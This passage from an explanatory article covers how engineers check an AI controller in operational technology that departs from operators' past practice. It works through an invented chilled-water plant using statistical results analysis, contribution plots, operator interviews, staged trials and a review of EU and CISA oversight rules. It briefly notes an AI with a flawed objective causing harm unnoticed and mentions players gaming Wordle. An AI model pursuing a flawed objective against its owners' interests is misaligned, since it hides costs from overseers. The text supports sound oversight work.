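*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies on using AI securely in the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

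Investigators can often check a sensor reading by using physics to calculate the same quantity from other measurements. In the invented chilled-water plant, suppose the flow meter shows 60 litres a second and the water comes back 6°C warmer than it left. That makes a cooling load of about 1,510 kW, which one 1,570 kW chiller could carry at 96% of its capacity. But the cooling towers are shedding 2,100 kW of heat, 300 kW of it from the compressors, so the true load must be about 1,800 kW. The flow meter therefore reads about 16% low, and the load is too large for one chiller.

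To test whether changed conditions caused the departure, the engineer can run the AI in a simulator with the old electricity tariff or the old equipment. If the AI then behaves as the operators did, the change explains the departure. The objective may still be wrong, though, because new conditions can expose a flaw that had no effect before.

### Results analysis

An optimiser may also propose new settings only because its measurements are noisy. Chemical engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s in *real-time optimisation*, in which software repeatedly uses live measurements to correct a model of the plant and then calculates the most profitable settings. Noise in the measurements changes the calculated settings even when the plant has not changed.

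*Results analysis* tests whether a proposed change is bigger than noise alone would likely produce. In *Online Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, Miletic and Marlin (1998) based this test on control charts and applied only the significant changes to the plant. In their case studies, making fewer changes increased profit because the test rejected most changes due to noise and kept most of the meaningful ones.

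Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, use the same approach with Hotelling's T-squared:

T² = (u′ − u)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (u′ − u)

Here u is the list of current settings and u′ is the proposed list. Q describes how much noise alone makes the proposed settings vary, separately and together. For a single setting, T² is the square of the change measured in standard deviations.

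Suppose noise moves the chilled-water AI's preferred temperature with a standard deviation of 0.3°C. A proposal to go from 9.0°C to 9.4°C has a T² of 1.8, which is below the limit of about 7.3 for 50 readings and a 1% false-alarm rate, so it could easily be noise. The original move from 7°C to 9°C has a T² of 44, so noise can't explain it.

Cheng and Zafiriou tried the test on a simulated reactor with two settings and 1.2% measurement noise. Without the test, the software got close to the best settings in 22 rounds but then kept adjusting them. With it, the software stopped making changes at that point, having wrongly rejected only one earlier change. They acknowledge that the continued adjustments reduced profit only slightly in this case, so the main benefit was avoiding unnecessary changes.

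Many plants also limit how far the software may move a setting at one time. If the limit is 0.2°C, each step towards 9°C may look like noise. *Results analysis for trust constrained real-time optimization* (Zhang, Nadler and Forbes, 2001) reports that such limits can seriously degrade the earlier tests. Its method also tests the optimisation's dual variables, which measure how much more profit a slightly looser limit would allow. A clearly positive value shows that the optimum lies beyond the limit, even if the permitted step is small.

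The process model needs a separate check because, if two of its parameters have nearly the same effect on the measurements, the data can't separate them and the estimates may vary widely. Miletic and Marlin, in *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, describe a test that can stop such estimates from reaching the optimiser.

All of these methods take the objective as given. In Cheng and Zafiriou's reactor, profit is the value of two products minus the cost of two raw materials. If the designer had forgotten a third cost, the calculated optimum would be consistently wrong and would still pass the test as real. The chilled-water AI's move to 9°C would also pass, whether the operators had been wasteful or careful.

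### Contribution plots

Next, the reviewer needs to know which readings make the distance large. The squared prediction error is a sum with one term per reading, so an engineer can draw each term as a bar in a chart called a *contribution plot*.

In the chilled-water plant, each of the two chillers' loads contributed 36 to the error of 72. Suppose the engineer adds the water temperature to the readings and the model explains none of its variation. At 9°C, the water is five standard deviations above the operators' average, so it adds five squared, or 25, to the error. The plot then shows two departures, the idle chiller and the warmer water, which may have different causes.

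The bars can also be high for a healthy instrument. Suppose both chillers are running at their usual 48% but the second one's load meter has failed and reads zero. Because the model is built on the two loads agreeing, it divides the discrepancy equally and gives each chiller a contribution of 9, an effect engineers call *smearing*. T-squared helps distinguish this failure from the AI's real change. It is about 9 for the failed meter, because the total load appears to have halved, and zero for the AI's change, which leaves the total as it was.

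An engineer can split a KL divergence in a similar way, by action and by operating condition, to see when the AI departs from past practice. The engineer can also count how often the AI chooses settings that operators rarely used, a signal that separated the Wordle hackers from the much better player.

### Asking the operators

Operators can give reasons that the log doesn't contain. The facility managers at Luo and colleagues' sites found it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule, and operators probably will too, so a reviewer should show them a specific departure and ask what could go wrong with it. "Why did you start the second chiller at two o'clock on 3 July?" will probably get a better answer than "Why do you run two chillers?"

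It also makes sense to interview people separately, before telling them how much the AI saves, and to include maintenance staff and recent retirees. Three independent mentions of the same breakdown are better evidence than a crew's agreed account.

Operators' answers are only leads. At Texas City, operators had a good reason for keeping the tower level high but didn't know how dangerous it was. An answer like "We've always done it that way" doesn't prove that a habit is useless, because the person who knew the reason may have left.

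### Adding the suspected missing term

Suppose the operators say that they ran the second chiller as a backup. The engineer can test this by adding the cost of an interruption to the AI's objective and re-optimising in a simulator:

new cost = electricity + w × chance of an interruption

The weight w is what one interruption costs the owners. As in the earlier calculation, the second chiller costs €100 a day to run and prevents an interruption on one day in 500.

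| Cost of an interruption, w | Expected daily cost of having no running backup | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €10 | Runs one chiller |
| €50,000 | €100 | Either |
| €80,000 | €160 | Runs two chillers |

The AI brings the idle chiller back into use once w passes €50,000. If an interruption would actually cost the owners €80,000, the missing term is the likely cause of the departure. If it would cost €5,000, the AI would still run one chiller after the objective was corrected, so the missing term doesn't explain the departure.

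Wear alone, by contrast, probably isn't a good reason to run two chillers. Suppose a chiller costs €300,000 and normally lasts 20 years, or €15,000 a year. Running one chiller instead of two saves €36,500 a year, so extra wear would cancel the saving only if it cut the machine's life to under six years. That seems implausible for a machine running within its rated load.

The weight has to be set outside the exercise, ideally by someone who hasn't seen the results, because a large enough weight on a suitable term can remove almost any departure. An engineer could add a reward for running two chillers, and the AI would run two, but the engineer would learn nothing about what the owners want. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem also shows that fitting past behaviour isn't enough.

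An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts another pattern in the log. If operators ran two chillers to protect a clinic that closes at six, they should have been more willing to run just one at night. If they also ran two all night, habit is a more likely explanation. The engineer should also repeat the training several times with and without the new term, because a learned controller can behave differently from one training run to the next by chance.

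### Outcomes the objective doesn't count

Even if a new term removes the departure, the objective may still lack other terms. The reviewer should list what the objective leaves out and look for evidence on each item, starting with the equipment and people next to whatever the AI is optimising. For the chilled-water plant, that means the cooling towers' electricity use, pump speed, room humidity and tenant complaints. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so a room can be at the right temperature and still feel clammy.

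The direction of an effect isn't always obvious. A chiller running alone works harder, but if the two machines take turns, each runs half as many hours, so total wear might go up or down. Vibration readings, oil samples and start counts would give an early indication, but only if someone collects them before and after the change.

### Staged trials

When the evidence is still unclear and the departure is reversible, owners can try the departure on a small scale. CISA recommends testing an AI on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. The live stage can start with one unit in mild weather. A trial also lets owners see how the flagged action turns out, which they can't do if they block it.

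The number of days depends on the size of the saving, δ, compared with the day-to-day variation, σ. For a trial that compares equal numbers of days under the old and new methods, each method needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

days. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If daily energy use varies by 6%:

| True saving | Days under each method |
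|---|---|
| 12% | 4 |
| 6% | 16 |
| 3% | 63 |
| 1% | 565 |

Detecting a 3% saving therefore takes 126 days in total. Correcting for the weather shortens the trial to 32 days under each method if it removes half the variance. Runs of similar days lengthen the trial, because ten days in one heatwave provide less evidence than ten scattered days. A four-day trial is too short to trust, whatever the formula gives.

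The trial needs a stopping rule, written before it starts. Limits on harm should apply continuously. For example, the owners might restore the old controls at once if humidity passes 65% or the idle chiller fails a test start. The test for benefit should wait for the planned date. If the owners check every week for 18 weeks and stop at the first result that passes the 5% test, a change with no effect has about a 12% chance of looking like a saving, compared with 2.5% for a single test. They can check early if they use a stricter test each time. Five evenly spaced checks at about the 1.6% level keep the overall chance of a false difference, in either direction, near 5%.

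A trial long enough to measure the energy saving can easily miss the harm. If running one chiller causes an interruption on one day in 500, a 63-day trial has an 88% chance of having no interruptions. A bearing that will now last five years instead of ten will probably also look fine when the trial ends. The trial can confirm the benefit included in the objective while wrongly suggesting that nothing else has got worse, so the engineer should estimate rare failures separately, from equipment records and tests of the backup.

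### Closing a case

If the objective was flawed, engineers correct it, retrain the controller and put the new version through the same checks. If the departure was an improvement, a named person adds the new practice to the baseline, along with the conditions in which it applies and the evidence for it. Unlike a rolling baseline, this requires someone to approve the change. If there is too little evidence to tell, the case should stay open, with temporary limits on the AI.

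Drug manufacturing offers a useful model for widening permitted practice. Under ICH Q8, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, a manufacturer can propose a *design space*, a set of combinations of materials and process settings that it has shown will assure the product's quality. Once a regulator has assessed and approved the design space, the manufacturer can move within it without new approval, because such moves don't count as changes. Moving outside it normally requires new approval.

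At the chilled-water plant, engineers may have shown that running one chiller at 7°C is safe and that running two at 9°C is safe, without having tested one at 9°C. Separate ranges for the number of chillers and the temperature would permit that untested combination, but a design space can exclude it. A design space could also allow a single chiller only when the other is ready to start.

The comparison is limited because a drug company can test its product against a specification, whereas plant owners worry about qualities they haven't listed. An AI with a flawed objective could also do harm inside the approved region, where the alarm would no longer sound. Approval should therefore lapse when the equipment, the tenants or the objective changes.

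### What the rules ask of overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) examines Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the system, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

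The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start dates for these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those connected with products in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by then, the requirements apply only if the design later changes significantly. Correcting an objective might count as such a change, so owners should take legal advice before assuming that an old controller is exempt.

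Article 14 won't apply to many plant controllers. Annex III includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI there is high-risk only if it is intended for use as a safety component. The 2026 regulation adds that software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also removes machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

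An AI that saves electricity in an office's chilled-water plant is therefore probably exempt. In a clinic, the AI's failure could endanger patients, but it would still be exempt unless it belonged to a listed use or a covered product.

A divergence alarm could help overseers notice unexpected performance, but installing one doesn't show that they can deal with what they notice. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to evaluate oversight. Checklists are cheap but may miss whether oversight works, while experiments that test whether overseers catch errors are expensive and may not carry over to other settings. A company could run a modest experiment by adding a few simulated controllers with known flaws to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

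CISA's guidance is voluntary and more specific about plants. It advises owners to:

- define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and log the AI's inputs and outputs;
- put recommendations through the existing change-management process, and limit active control by AI without a person in the loop;
- compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones;
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and keep staff able to run the plant by hand.

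Most of this fits the procedure above. The advice on active control is harder to apply to systems that act every five minutes, unless people approve limits on the actions rather than each action. A known good state also differs from usual practice, as Texas City shows. Neither Article 14 nor the guidance specifically calls for owners to compare an AI with how people used to run the plant.

### The chilled-water plant resolved

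In the chilled-water plant, the meters are accurate and the tariff hasn't changed. The contribution plot points to the idle chiller and the warmer water, and two operators say separately that the second chiller was there for a clinic.

Suppose first that the clinic is still a tenant and an interruption would cost €80,000. Running one chiller saves €100 a day but adds €160 a day in expected interruption costs, so the owners lose €60 a day on average. The electricity meter would show only the saving, and more than a year would typically pass before an interruption. The operators were right about the backup, and the objective was flawed because it left out the cost of interruptions. Once the objective includes that cost, the AI runs two chillers while the clinic is open.

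It still sends out water at 9°C, because the new term doesn't involve temperature. That departure needs its own trial, which would take 16 days under each method if the warmer water saves 6%. If the rooms stay dry enough and the pumps stay below full speed, the owners can keep about half of the original 12% saving and add 9°C water with two chillers to the baseline.

Now suppose the clinic moved out last year and an interruption would cost the remaining offices €5,000. Running one chiller saves €100 a day and adds €10 in expected interruption costs, a net gain of €90. Running both was a sensible precaution while the clinic was there, but became wasteful when it left. The alarm still found an omission, since the objective has no term for interruptions, but the omission does no harm here. Engineers should add the term anyway and, after a trial of the full combination, add running one chiller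 at 9°C to the baseline for times when the other is ready to start.

They should keep inspecting the bearings, since a short trial can't settle how much they will wear. The case record should also say that the change was made because the clinic moved out, so that someone reopens the case if a new tenant needs guaranteed cooling.
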